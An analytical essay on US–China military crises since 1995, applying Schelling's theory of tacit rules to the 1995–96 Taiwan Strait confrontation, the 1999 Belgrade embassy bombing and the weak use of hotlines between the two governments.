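# US–China crises since 1995 and the weakness of unwritten rules between the two powers

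## What counts as a rule between rivals

Since 1995 the United States and China have had a series of military crises and near crises, many of them over Taiwan or over American ships and aircraft operating close to the Chinese coast. In the same years the two governments opened telephone links between their leaders and their defence ministries, and signed agreements on how their forces should behave when they meet. The links have been of little help in crises. In *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), Freeman and McFarland, two scholars of Chinese foreign policy, find that Beijing rarely uses them once a crisis has begun. Washington and Moscow, which had far more nuclear weapons aimed at each other, developed more shared habits during the Cold War.

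Some of those habits were tacit rules, meaning limits on conduct that both rivals keep to and expect each other to keep to, though neither has signed them. Two neighbours who no longer speak may each stop mowing at the same row of stones, and each would be startled to find the other's mower across it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling put getting along with such a neighbour in the same class as jockeying in a traffic jam or fighting a limited war, because in all of them people have to settle on terms although they cannot or will not negotiate. The expectation matters as much as the conduct, because if neither neighbour has any reason to cross the stones, their staying put is a coincidence. The surest way to tell a rule from a coincidence is to watch the reaction when somebody crosses.

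A written agreement is a signed text on conduct or communication, whether legally binding or not. A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or militaries for urgent messages. It is useless if the other side doesn't answer, so it depends on a tacit rule that urgent calls get a prompt answer. Freeman and McFarland suggest that American officials may have carried that expectation over from their dealings with Moscow and assumed that Beijing shared it.

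### Crises and near crises

According to Swaine's *Understanding the Historical Record*, Americans usually define a political-military crisis as a situation that involves core interests, time pressure, and the chance to gain or lose a great deal, possibly through war. In a full crisis, the parties also know or believe that there is a threat of serious fighting. A near crisis has the same clash of interests and time pressure but no realistic prospect of fighting. Swaine counts the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–96 as a full crisis, though many American officials apparently did not. He classes the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision as near crises, which he argues still matter because they damage relations and can make a later full crisis more likely.

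Whether an episode counts as a crisis depends on what each side believes, and their beliefs may differ. In the autumn of 2020, according to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders thought American military action might be imminent. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that President Trump was not going to manufacture a crisis before the election. Beijing may have considered this a crisis, though Washington probably did not.

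Swaine argues that for most Chinese speakers *weiji*, the word for crisis, means a perilous situation that calls for wariness. He rejects the popular claim that the word joins "danger" to "opportunity" and that the Chinese therefore see an opportunity in every crisis. The second syllable here means something like "a critical moment". He does find that some Chinese analysts treat crises as a normal and sometimes lengthy feature of international politics, while Americans tend to see them as short, abnormal breaks, but he doubts that this difference has had much effect on how the two governments behave.

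### Five conditions for an unwritten limit

Schelling's book and a companion article imply, but do not list, five conditions under which an unwritten limit can hold: both sides can see a breach, the line is obvious, each side gains from the other's restraint, each can answer a breach in kind, and the two can clear up doubts in time.

The most practical of these conditions is being able to see a breach. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an article dating from 1960, Schelling (2005) described "traffic rules" for patrolling bombers that nobody had negotiated. American crews stayed on their own side of certain lines, which the Russians could presumably recognise and, to some extent, monitor for crossings. He was less certain about the halt in nuclear testing that both powers were then observing, because without inspections neither could rule out small, disguised tests by the other.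 In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (2011) list imperfect intelligence among the uncertainties that complicate restraint, along with deliberate misrepresentation and problems of interpretation and control. Control is a particular difficulty in encounters at sea and in the air, because a radar operator can see that a fighter has come too close but not whether the pilot was acting on orders.

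Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. His sample was small and, as he admitted, unscientific (he was working in New Haven, whose trains run to Grand Central), but it illustrated his point that people can converge on whatever stands out. He argued that limits in war work the same way, so they have to differ in kind from the alternatives. The armies of the Second World War could converge on "no gas", but "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which they had no way to settle.

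Schelling also used the Taiwan Strait as an example. A line between the Communist and Nationalist forces could hold there because an island is a single unit and an attack across water clearly ends the arrangement. There is no such clear limit on how near a foreign reconnaissance plane may come to a coast while it stays outside national airspace, since sixty miles and a hundred miles differ only in degree. An obvious line may also be unfair. Schelling thought a rival would often have to accept a line that favoured the other side because there was no other that both could recognise. The median line, an unofficial line down the middle of the Strait that Chinese and Taiwanese military aircraft long stayed behind, was obvious enough, but it suited Taipei better than Beijing, which regards the whole island as its own.

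Rivals can gain from each other's restraint without trusting each other. The Americans and the Soviets both wanted to avoid false alarms and accidental war, and Schelling suspected that they would understand each other better if they admitted their distrust. But one side may benefit from the danger. Schelling imagined two people in a plane, one of whom refuses to discuss where they would meet if they had to bail out. The other then sits quietly, since a crash would separate them for good. A government might likewise decline to discuss limits on war to keep its rival cautious. Freeman and McFarland attribute very similar reasoning to Beijing, which they say sees crisis hotlines as seat belts that encourage a speeding driver, the US military near China's coast. If Chinese leaders do think this way, better hotlines will not change their minds.

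An unwritten limit has force because each side can respond to a breach in kind. Schelling argued that the main sanction behind any arms limit, signed or unsigned, was each side's expectation that the other would abstain only as long as it did. The nuclear testing halt ended this way in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. Limits are easier to keep when each side commits in small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too, both have reason to cheat, but if they pay in instalments, neither risks more than one. Responding where the breach happened also helps, because retaliation elsewhere leaves the other side guessing where it will stop. American aircraft patrol off China far more often than Chinese aircraft patrol off the United States, so Beijing has few equivalent flights to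 call off or step up. According to Freeman and McFarland, it usually responds by suspending military contacts.

That response weakens the remaining condition, since military contacts are one of the main ways to clear up doubts. Governments that rely on informal restraint communicate through press conferences, leaks, remarks to third parties and the movements of their forces, all of which are ambiguous. Schelling observed that the letter of a signed text can be clear even when its spirit is in doubt, but that without a text "the spirit bears most of the burden". He therefore wanted rivals to settle beforehand who would send and receive messages, on what authority and over what equipment. He feared that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact might spoil the chance of keeping a nuclear war limited. After the 2001 collision, when the stakes were far lower, China's foreign ministry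 took twelve hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, which shows how far the two governments were from having the arrangements he wanted.

Meeting all five conditions makes a rule more likely to hold but does not guarantee it. Schelling called most tacit limits uncertain and insecure because nobody has even nominally promised to honour them. He also doubted that a written document would add much to the restraint both powers showed over using nuclear weapons in a limited war.

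### The Cold War yardstick and the US–China timeline

Washington and Moscow nevertheless signed a number of agreements. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it dozens of times, according to Freeman and McFarland. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 (INCSEA) set rules for ships and aircraft meeting at sea, and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covered other forces operating near each other. Some unwritten restraints came before these agreements. Schelling thought that by 1960 neither power jammed the other's military communications or harassed its strategic forces, and that both abstained from assassination. This was one American's impression, and he wondered whether the U-2 affair that May, when Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, would undo some of these restraints.

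Washington and Beijing have tended to set up new mechanisms after a quarrel. The talks that produced the 1998 presidential phone link, for instance, began after the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan. The latest round came out of a summit in Washington in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed at the summit to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. They were still negotiating the memorandum in mid-November. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian summary of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, attributed the slow pace to disagreements inside the US administration.

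Routine meetings continued. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) covers the crisis working group, and China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) covers the yearly maritime safety talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding on military AI after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen.

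The timeline uses Swaine's labels for the crises up to 2001. The labels from 2016 on come from applying his test to later events and are open to argument, especially the one for the 2022 visit.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Confrontation in the Taiwan Strait | Crisis |
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) sets up regular safety talks | Written agreement |
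| April 1998 | Foreign ministers announce a secure phone link between the presidents | Hotline |
| May 1999 | US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Near crisis |
| April 2001 | US Navy EP-3 and Chinese J-8 fighter collide | Near crisis |
| February 2008 | Defence ministries agree on the Defense Telephone Link | Hotline |
| 2014 | Two non-binding memoranda, on notice of major military activities and on safe conduct in encounters | Written agreement |
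| 2015 | Defence ministries add video calls to the Defense Telephone Link | Hotline |
| 2016 | Governments open a hotline on cybercrime | Hotline |
| December 2016 | Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | Near crisis |
| 2020 | Militaries set up the crisis working group | Talks |
| Autumn 2020 | Milley reassures his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link | Hotline call |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Crisis or near crisis |
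| February 2023 | US forces shoot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon | Near crisis |
| November 2025 | US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announces new military channels | Announcement |
| September 2026 | Leaders agree on the AI incident channel and on a future military crisis memorandum | Agreement to act |
| 2–3 November 2026 | Crisis working group holds its fourth meeting, in Washington | Talks |
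| 18–20 November 2026 | MMCA annual session in Shanghai | Talks |
| November 2026 | By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Reported understanding |

### What each kind of evidence can show

A case history can establish who moved first, who telephoned and how long the silence lasted, but motive is harder to establish. The twelve-hour wait in 2001 could have been a deliberate attempt by the ministry to put pressure on Washington. It could equally have resulted from the system Freeman and McFarland describe, in which no official wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response.

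The record of hotline calls covers less but is easier to interpret, because each call was either answered or not. Much of it comes from American officials, who have their own reasons for publicising a refusal. But in 2023 the Chinese defence ministry publicly defended its refusal of a call, saying that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for one.

Counts of flights and intercepts depend heavily on who is counting. In an intercept, an aircraft approaches a foreign aircraft to identify it, escort it or turn it away. One air force may record an approach as dangerous while the other records it as a lawful escort. A rising total may reflect more flights, closer flying or a greater willingness to publish incidents.

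The text of an agreement shows what two governments were willing to sign, which is some guide to their intentions but a poor guide to their conduct. At the Shanghai session in November 2026, the two militaries reviewed how they had carried out the 2014 memorandum on safe conduct, but China Military Online's account of the meeting mentions no encounters.

Strategists' writings give reasons, which the other sources mostly lack. But strategists seldom decide whether to answer the phone in a crisis, and some of what they publish is meant to persuade foreign readers.

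This material overrepresents failures, because a limit that both sides keep produces no collision or protest and so leaves hardly any record. Schelling compiled his 1960 list largely by noticing what was not happening, and the same method yields at least one candidate here. As far as the public record shows, neither military has opened fire on the other's crewed ships or aircraft in three decades of close encounters. It is difficult to say whether this reflects a tacit rule or fear of the consequences, and Schelling would not have drawn a sharp line between the two.

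## The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96

The first crisis in the timeline grew out of a plan by Lee Teng-hui, the president of Taiwan, to speak at a reunion at Cornell, where he had studied. Washington had kept only unofficial ties with Taipei since 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing instead, and no president of Taiwan had made such a visit since. In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Lee would be "inconsistent" with those unofficial ties, but the White House approved one on 22 May.

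Ross (2000), in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, presents the decision to grant Lee Teng-hui a visa as a surrender to Congress, after the House voted 360–0 and the Senate 97–1 in favour of it. Gunness and Saunders (2022), in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, trace the votes to a lobbying campaign by a Washington firm, which had a $4.5 million contract with an institute funded by the Kuomintang, then Taiwan's ruling party. The White House did not intend the visa as a message to China. But the United States had also sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992 and upgraded its dealings with Taiwanese officials in 1994, steps that Global Taiwan Institute's *Reflections on 25 Years Ago* (2021) sets beside the visa. Chinese leaders saw all three as a single policy drifting towards support for Taiwan's independence.

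Christopher had mentioned to Qian that support for a visa was growing in Congress, but by Ross's account he never suggested that the policy might change. Richard Bush, a former head of the American Institute in Taiwan, which handles Washington's unofficial relations with the island, thinks the hint was clear enough. In his chapter of *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress*, edited by Scobell and Wortzel (2005), he faults Beijing for believing what it wanted to believe. Chinese officials were used to settling Taiwan matters with the executive branch, and they seem not to have taken the remark about Congress seriously.

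### From the July missiles to the New York summit

Lee visited from 7 to 10 June and gave a speech that repeatedly used the phrase "Republic of China on Taiwan", which sounded to Beijing like a claim to statehood. China cancelled official visits, recalled its ambassador from Washington and broke off its semi-official dialogue with Taipei. On 18 July its state news agency announced missile tests, and between 21 and 24 July the PLA fired six DF-15 ballistic missiles into the sea north-east of Taiwan. Gunness and Saunders put the target area 80 miles from the island, Ross about 100. Gunness and Saunders, citing a declassified American intelligence report, add that Chinese leaders chose the launches from several options, some of them more aggressive. In 1995 the PLA had little else it could use at short notice.

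China gave Washington and Taipei no warning of the launches beyond the public notice. A foreign ministry spokesman said the aim was to make the Americans see how much relations with China mattered. American officials took the missiles mainly as a warning to Taiwan and a sign that President Jiang Zemin needed to look tough at home. They responded mildly, saying the tests did not contribute to peace and stability in the area.

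The first high-level meeting after the visa took place in Brunei on 1 August. Christopher gave Qian a confidential letter in which President Clinton told Jiang that the United States opposed independence for Taiwan. Christopher also told Qian that future visits by Taiwan's leaders would be "personal, unofficial, and rare", but the letter did not contain that promise. Qian wanted more than a spoken assurance. Beijing was asking for a fourth communiqué, covering such visits, to add to the joint statements of 1972, 1979 and 1982 on which the relationship rested.

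The PLA held a second round of exercises off the Chinese coast from 15 to 25 August. Ross counts missile tests among them, while Gunness and Saunders describe only live fire by ships and aircraft. Undersecretary of State Peter Tarnoff was in Beijing as the exercises ended. The American side recalled that he repeated Christopher's assurances, but Qian later wrote that Tarnoff had offered firmer restrictions, which more or less satisfied China. Because the restrictions were unwritten, each government could leave the talks with its own version of them. Clinton and Jiang met in New York on 24 October, and American officials believed the matter was closed.

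Beijing did not consider the matter closed and had turned its attention to Taiwan's elections. In November some 17,000 troops and 300 vessels took part in exercises that included a mock landing on Dongshan, an island off the Chinese coast. The US government made almost no public comment. Ross, who interviewed several of the officials involved, reports that they saw China as the injured party, thought it needed to let off steam, and wanted Taiwan to learn that provoking China had consequences. Chinese policy advisers told him that their leaders took Washington's calm as a sign that it had not yet understood their message, and decided that the next exercise would have to be more alarming. Gunness and Saunders report that the PLA came to think an American military response unlikely, and they quote a senior Chinese official's remark that Americans "value Los Angeles more" than Taipei. Bush considers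 it an open question whether the mild reaction encouraged Beijing, but it was at least a poor way to convey disapproval.

On 19 December the *Nimitz* became the first American aircraft carrier to sail through the Taiwan Strait since 1979. According to Ross, the navy was avoiding bad weather and did not publicise the passage, and American officials believed that the Chinese had not noticed. Taiwan's government revealed it to the press in late January, as Taiwan prepared for its first democratic presidential election. The disclosure made a routine detour look like a signal of American backing for Taipei.

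### March 1996

More than 100,000 Chinese troops gathered in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, in the weeks before the election. On 4 or 5 March (accounts differ), Beijing announced missile tests in two zones off Keelung and Kaohsiung, Taiwan's main northern and southern ports. Gunness and Saunders place the zones less than 50 miles from the ports, and Ross says one was barely 20 miles from Keelung. Chinese analysts told Ross that their leaders chose the sites carefully because they thought missiles landing far away would impress neither Taipei nor Washington. In *China's Threats to Taiwan Challenge U.S. Leadership in Asia*, published on 6 March, Fisher (1996) described everything China had done since Lee's visit as military intimidation of a new democracy.

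The PLA fired three missiles early on 8 March, when it was still 7 March in Washington. Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, was there for previously arranged talks with Anthony Lake, the national security adviser. Christopher and the defence secretary, William Perry, joined them for dinner. Perry called the launches reckless and told Liu that military action against Taiwan would have "grave consequences". Liu replied that China had no intention of using force against the island, but the Americans were not sure whether to believe him.

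Lake spent the following day with Liu and described how the administration hoped to improve relations after the crisis. *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (Wu 2008), a study by a Chinese scholar, bases this account on that of China's ambassador at the time, who was present. The two governments did not yet have a hotline, and this was their best conversation during the crisis. Liu received both the threat and the reassurance within about a day, from people with the authority to give them. This depended on Liu having already booked the trip.

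Perry first wanted to send a carrier group through the Strait. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the ships farther from China's coastal weapons, and officials at the State Department and the National Security Council wanted something less provocative. At a meeting in Perry's office on 9 March (10 March in Ross's account), they agreed to send two carrier groups but keep them out of the Strait. The *Independence*, already in the region, took up a position east of Taiwan with more than 100 journalists on board. The *Nimitz* came from the Persian Gulf at a deliberately slow pace and stayed nearer the Philippines. Ten years later, a senior PLA officer told Wu that the Americans had promised Beijing to keep the carriers out of the Strait.

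Keeping carriers out of the Strait is a good example of what Schelling meant by an obvious line, since a carrier is either in the Strait or it isn't. Wu thinks a transit would very probably have brought more missiles, or submarine manoeuvres against the carriers. China announced the dates and places of its exercises and, by Wu's account, privately told Washington that the final landing drill would stay on the Chinese island of Pingtan. China went ahead with live fire from 12 March, launched a fourth missile on the 13th and began the landing drill on the 18th, though bad weather cut it down. On 23 March Lee won the election easily, with 54 per cent of the vote according to Gunness and Saunders and 52 according to Ross, and the PLA stood down.

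### Had anyone planned to fight?

American and Taiwanese analysts both concluded at the time that China was staging a show of force. Two well-placed spies in the PLA's logistics department had passed the exercise plans to Taiwan. Perry said publicly that China could not mount an invasion and that an attack would be "a dumb thing" for it to do. The PLA seems to have given Jiang similar advice. The restraint also fits a longer pattern. In *China's Use of Force, 1950–96, and Taiwan*, Whiting found that Beijing had balanced risk-taking with risk management in all eight Chinese military engagements he examined. In late February, Clinton received a briefing on options that went as far as nuclear weapons. Several people in the room remembered him saying that they had to do all they could to avoid that.

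Neither the United States nor China wanted a war, but one could have started on Taiwan's small outlying islands. Gunness and Saunders interviewed 17 American and 12 Taiwanese former officials and scholars, and found that Taiwan's planners at one point believed they had specific intelligence of a PLA plan to seize Dongju. The garrison had orders to fight back with full force if attacked, and some officials thought that losing territory would oblige Taiwan to counterattack. American analysts judged such a seizure unlikely and do not recall worrying about it much. If it had happened, Washington might have learned only afterwards that Taiwan considered the island worth fighting for.

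Beijing and Taipei had also lost their private channel. According to Bush, trusted representatives of the two leaderships had met for more than four years, but the meetings stopped with Lee's trip to America. Taiwan's forces improvised to prevent a mistake. One interviewee told Gunness and Saunders that the air force had turned off its encryption so that the PLA could overhear some of its radio traffic and know it was ready. Washington opened a better channel to Taipei on 11 March, when Clinton's deputy national security adviser secretly met the head of Taiwan's National Security Council in New York and persuaded him to put off Taiwan's own exercises.

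### Who got what they wanted

Whether the carriers deterred Beijing depends on what it would otherwise have done. If China never meant to attack, the carriers did not prevent an attack. They may have prevented some missile tests, since China apparently dropped two that would have sent missiles directly over Taiwan. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of deterrence in March 1996, but it is ambiguous. Ross thinks Beijing either felt it had already made its point or had grown more cautious because of the carriers, and he does not choose between the two.

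Ross argues that both sides succeeded because they had different goals. China wanted Washington to stop moving closer to Taiwan, while the United States wanted its allies and rivals to believe that it would act when challenged. He disagrees with scholars such as John Garver and Arthur Waldron, who held that Chinese force had pushed Clinton into retreat and that America needed to be tougher. Ross agrees that American policy changed, but he denies that this was a defeat, since the change returned policy to where it had stood in 1994.

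Ross's best evidence comes from comparing what American presidents said before and after the crisis. In 1995 Clinton put his opposition to Taiwanese independence in a confidential letter. In Shanghai in June 1998 he became the first president to say publicly that the United States did not support independence, "two Chinas", or Taiwan's membership of international bodies for sovereign states. The wording had softened from "oppose" to "does not support", so China's gain was that the commitment was now public. The American gain is harder to document. Chinese policy advisers told Ross that Beijing now assumed the United States would intervene in a war over Taiwan, and he reports that Asian governments privately approved of the carrier deployment but said little in public.

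Bush accepts that Beijing got some of what it wanted but thinks the costs were greater. Lee travelled less and Washington restrained him more, but people in Taiwan became more hostile to unification and other governments became more worried about China. Bush also thinks Beijing misjudged Lee, who objected to the terms offered for unification but did not rule it out in principle. He finds it troubling that Chinese leaders count the episode as a success. Ross's sources are a weakness here as well as a strength, because his Chinese interviewees were anonymous advisers to the government and the PLA, who were unlikely to call their own leadership's policy a failure. Lee's conduct also supports Bush's view, since by 1999 Lee was describing relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations, which was further than he had gone before the missiles.

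Ross and Bush agree that the crisis need not have happened. Ross blames Lee's diplomacy and a White House that let Congress make its China policy. Bush also blames Beijing's rigidity, which he thinks helped drive Lee to seek the visit. On either account, China's missile tests and the US naval deployments restored roughly the situation that Washington could have preserved by refusing Lee a visa.

### Agreements and armaments

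After the Taiwan Strait crisis, the United States and China reached several agreements that look encouraging on paper. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) and a presidential phone link, similar to the hotline that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, both date from early 1998. When Clinton went to Beijing that summer, the two sides also agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other.

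The new agreements are only loosely connected with the crisis, however. According to Ross, the administration came out of March 1996 convinced that it had to repair the relationship, and it chose to do so through an exchange of state visits. The agreements were part of that effort. None of them dealt with the visit that had caused the trouble or with the most dangerous feature of the crisis, missiles landing near ports. A phone link would have been useful in July 1995, when China launched missiles without sending any direct message, but in March 1996 the two governments were already talking, with Liu in Washington. Meanwhile, Washington kept refusing the one text that Beijing had asked for throughout, a written undertaking about Taiwan's leaders.

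Gunness and Saunders write that the American carriers convinced Chinese leaders to assume that the United States would intervene in any war over Taiwan. China raised its military budgets and invested in weapons that would make it dangerous for American forces to come near. In 1996, after the confrontation, it began negotiating to buy Russian *Sovremenny*-class destroyers, whose anti-ship missiles might make American commanders hesitate. It also deployed more ballistic missiles in Fujian. Ross concedes that some of this would have happened anyway, but thinks the crisis affected its pace and quality. The naval strategist James Holmes also sees these weapons as signals, since being able to put American ships at risk shows how much Taiwan matters to Beijing.

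The Pentagon drew a matching conclusion and made planning for war with China a priority. Its officials, alarmed at how little contact they had with Taiwan's armed forces, began to increase it. Wu lists further American steps that China had not expected, including more arms sales to Taiwan, work on regional missile defence and closer security ties with Japan.

The Soviet Union also built up its nuclear forces after the Cuban missile crisis, so an arms buildup does not by itself show that a scare has failed to produce rules. A more telling difference between the two crises is how frightened the two sides were. Winston Lord, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, insisted in 1996 that "we were not on the brink of war", and American intelligence had said the same all along. Ross reports that the Chinese reaction was closer to humiliation. Some officials were angry that the carriers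 had come even though China had promised not to attack, and they compared them to nineteenth-century gunboats. A government that thinks a stronger navy has bullied it is more likely to want a stronger navy of its own than to look for rules, which it would have reason to do if it thought it had narrowly escaped a war.

### Rules or habits

Two unwritten limits nevertheless seem to date from these months. The first concerns visits by Taiwan's leaders. Washington still let them stop in the United States on their way elsewhere, but watched them closely. When Vice-President Lien Chan passed through Los Angeles in January 1997, his spokesman met reporters at the airport, and the White House made Lien cut his stay short. In September that year Washington let Lee stop in Hawaii on condition that he made no appointments with state officials. Beijing protested about Lien's visa and, according to Ross,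 said little about later ones.

This comes fairly close to a tacit rule. Beijing expected the restraint, Washington knew it did, and both could see a breach because a speech by Taiwan's president is hard to hide. But the line was unclear, since "rare" and "unofficial" are matters of degree and Washington insisted on judging case by case. Congress and Taiwan's government, whose pressure had produced the 1995 visa, had not accepted any limit. The arrangement held as long as each White House found it worth enforcing.

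The second limit is that China fired no more missiles into the waters around Taiwan until August 2022. After Lee's "state-to-state" remark in 1999, it held exercises in Fujian and sent fighters farther out over the Strait, where they repeatedly crossed the median line, according to Ross, but it fired no missiles towards the island. Premier Zhu Rongji only made threats before Taiwan's 2000 election, which the candidate Beijing most disliked won.

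Bush thinks Beijing held back after 1996 because it gradually saw that its actions that year had backfired, probably winning votes for the candidate it was trying to weaken. That would have been reason enough to stop even if the Americans had promised nothing and expected nothing, so the restraint looks like a habit. It may instead have been half of a bargain in which Washington kept Taiwan's leaders out of the limelight and Beijing kept its missiles away from the ports. Both limits lasted for years, but two separate habits could have done the same, and neither government seems to have told the other that its restraint depended on the other's. Beijing fired missiles near Taiwan again after an American politician visited Taipei, another trip it had wanted Washington to stop.

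## The 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision

The Taiwan confrontation built up over months through decisions made in Beijing, Taipei and Washington, but the next two crises began with events that no leader on either side had chosen. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and on 1 April 2001 an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, an island off China's southern coast. Chinese citizens died both times, and the two governments could not agree on who was to blame. They already had a phone link between their presidents and regular safety talks between their militaries, but neither did much to shorten the disputes.

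### Five bombs on New Belgrade

NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia since late March 1999 over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. China objected that the UN Security Council had not approved the campaign. Wu adds that Beijing feared Washington might one day attack China on the pretext of protecting Xinjiang's minorities. In April Premier Zhu Rongji had offered large concessions in Washington in hopes of joining the World Trade Organization, but Clinton had declined to make a deal.

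Shortly before midnight in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, about 5:45 a.m. on Saturday 8 May in Beijing, a B-2 bomber that had flown from Missouri dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy, which its crew took for a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. The bombs killed three journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured more than 20 embassy staff.

Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, took the American explanation to Beijing in June. In *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, the text of his presentation, Pickering (1999) described a chain of mistakes that began when the CIA tried to turn a street address into the coordinates a guided bomb needs. The CIA knew that the Yugoslav agency had its headquarters at 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but none of the three maps available showed the building. An intelligence officer in Washington took landmarks with known street numbers about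 a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and assumed that the numbers there ran in the same sequence. The army teaches this method for finding the approximate location of distant places. The resulting coordinates were those of the embassy, some 300 metres from the agency's real headquarters.

The checks that should have caught the error all relied on the same bad information. The embassy had moved from Old Belgrade, but the military and intelligence databases, including the list of buildings not to bomb, still gave its old address. American diplomats had visited the new embassy and its address was in the phone book, but nobody consulted people who knew the location because nobody was looking for an embassy. One intelligence officer suspected the target was the wrong building, but missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up kept his doubts from senior commanders.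 He was still checking when the bombs fell.

### Six days to a phone call

Ambassador James Sasser apologised to the Foreign Ministry that Saturday morning, but more senior Americans were slower to use the word. The CIA director, George Tenet, and the defence secretary, William Cohen, issued a statement of deep regret. Clinton, touring tornado damage in Oklahoma, offered regrets and condolences while defending the air campaign. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright took a letter to the Chinese embassy in Washington that night. McCarthy and FlorCruz report in *Collateral Damage*, written for *Time*, that Ambassador Li Zhaoxing kept her waiting for 20 minutes. Her letter also accused China of siding with Yugoslav President Slobodan Milosevic.

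Wu considers these first responses slow and inadequate, because the Chinese word for "apology" implies accepting responsibility and "regret" does not. He suspects that Washington saw the bombing as the sort of mistake that happens in any military operation. The White House's declassified *Telcon with British Prime Minister Blair* (1999) gives this some support. On the afternoon of 8 May, Tony Blair told Clinton that "these things happen", and Clinton answered that he had said the same. But the two men were reassuring each other in the middle of a war, and Clinton had begun the conversation by calling the day "great", with evident sarcasm.

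Clinton wrote to Jiang on 9 May to apologise and tried to reach him on the presidential phone link, but Chinese officials declined to arrange the call. Jiang did not speak to him until the night of 14 May, more than six days after the bombing. In testimony to Congress that month, reproduced in USC US-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999), Assistant Secretary of State Stanley Roth called the delay "inexplicable".

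Sasser had trouble getting through too. Crowds gathered outside the US embassy on Saturday, many of them students the authorities had bused in, and by evening they were throwing rocks, paint and the occasional petrol bomb. On Sunday afternoon Sasser was trapped inside while another crowd smashed the windows of the residence, where his family was. He phoned his contacts in Beijing, but nobody answered. He then woke Li Zhaoxing in Washington, where it was the middle of the night, and asked him to get Beijing to send more police. In Chengdu, protesters burned the American consul general's residence.

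The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) describes the protests as spontaneous. Paul Godwin, a specialist on the Chinese military who wrote the chapter on both incidents in Scobell and Wortzel's volume, thinks the students were genuinely angry and that the authorities regulated and used their anger.

On 10 May China postponed high-level military contacts and talks on arms control, non-proliferation and international security, and suspended its human rights dialogue with Washington. The foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, gave Sasser four demands: a public apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment of those responsible. Clinton apologised publicly the same day. Chinese state media began reporting the American apologies on the 11th, when the protests were already dwindling. According to the Chinese Foreign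 Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), Jiang acknowledged Clinton's apology in their call on the 14th and told him that the demonstrations had been reasonable.

### An explanation few in China accepted

Pickering gave his presentation on 16 or 17 June (the two governments date it differently), and the Chinese side rejected it on five grounds. It argued that the Americans must have known where the embassy was, that everything suggested they knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade, and that it made no sense to aim bombs with a technique meant for soldiers in the field. It also argued that American analysts updated their databases often and kept targets clearly apart from protected sites, and that it was inconceivable that every review had missed the mistake.

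Pickering's presentation had dealt with most of this. He conceded that many Americans knew where the embassy was, but said nobody had entered its location in the databases because analysts gave priority to sites that might threaten American forces. Nobody had used the field technique for targeting before. He also argued that the United States had no motive to bomb the embassy, since Clinton had defended better relations with China against fierce criticism at home and Washington needed China's help in the Security Council to settle the Kosovo war.

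Clinton was defending the relationship with China, which is a strong argument against the idea that he ordered the strike. But Wu reports that Beijing mainly suspected "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services, who might have wanted to wreck that relationship. Pickering replied that the errors had arisen in three separate places, some of them as early as 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war. This makes a plot to corrupt the databases very unlikely. It does less to rule out that one officer chose the building on purpose, since the outdated databases would have let his choice through anyway. Pickering could only say that investigators had found no evidence of that.

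The London *Observer* and the Danish paper *Politiken* later quoted NATO military sources who alleged that the embassy had been relaying Yugoslav army radio signals and that the United States had bombed it for that reason, according to *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* by FAIR, an American media-watch group. Twenty years after the bombing, War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* said it was still largely regarded in China as deliberate. Wu thinks his own government may have reached its conclusion too soon and should have waited for more evidence.

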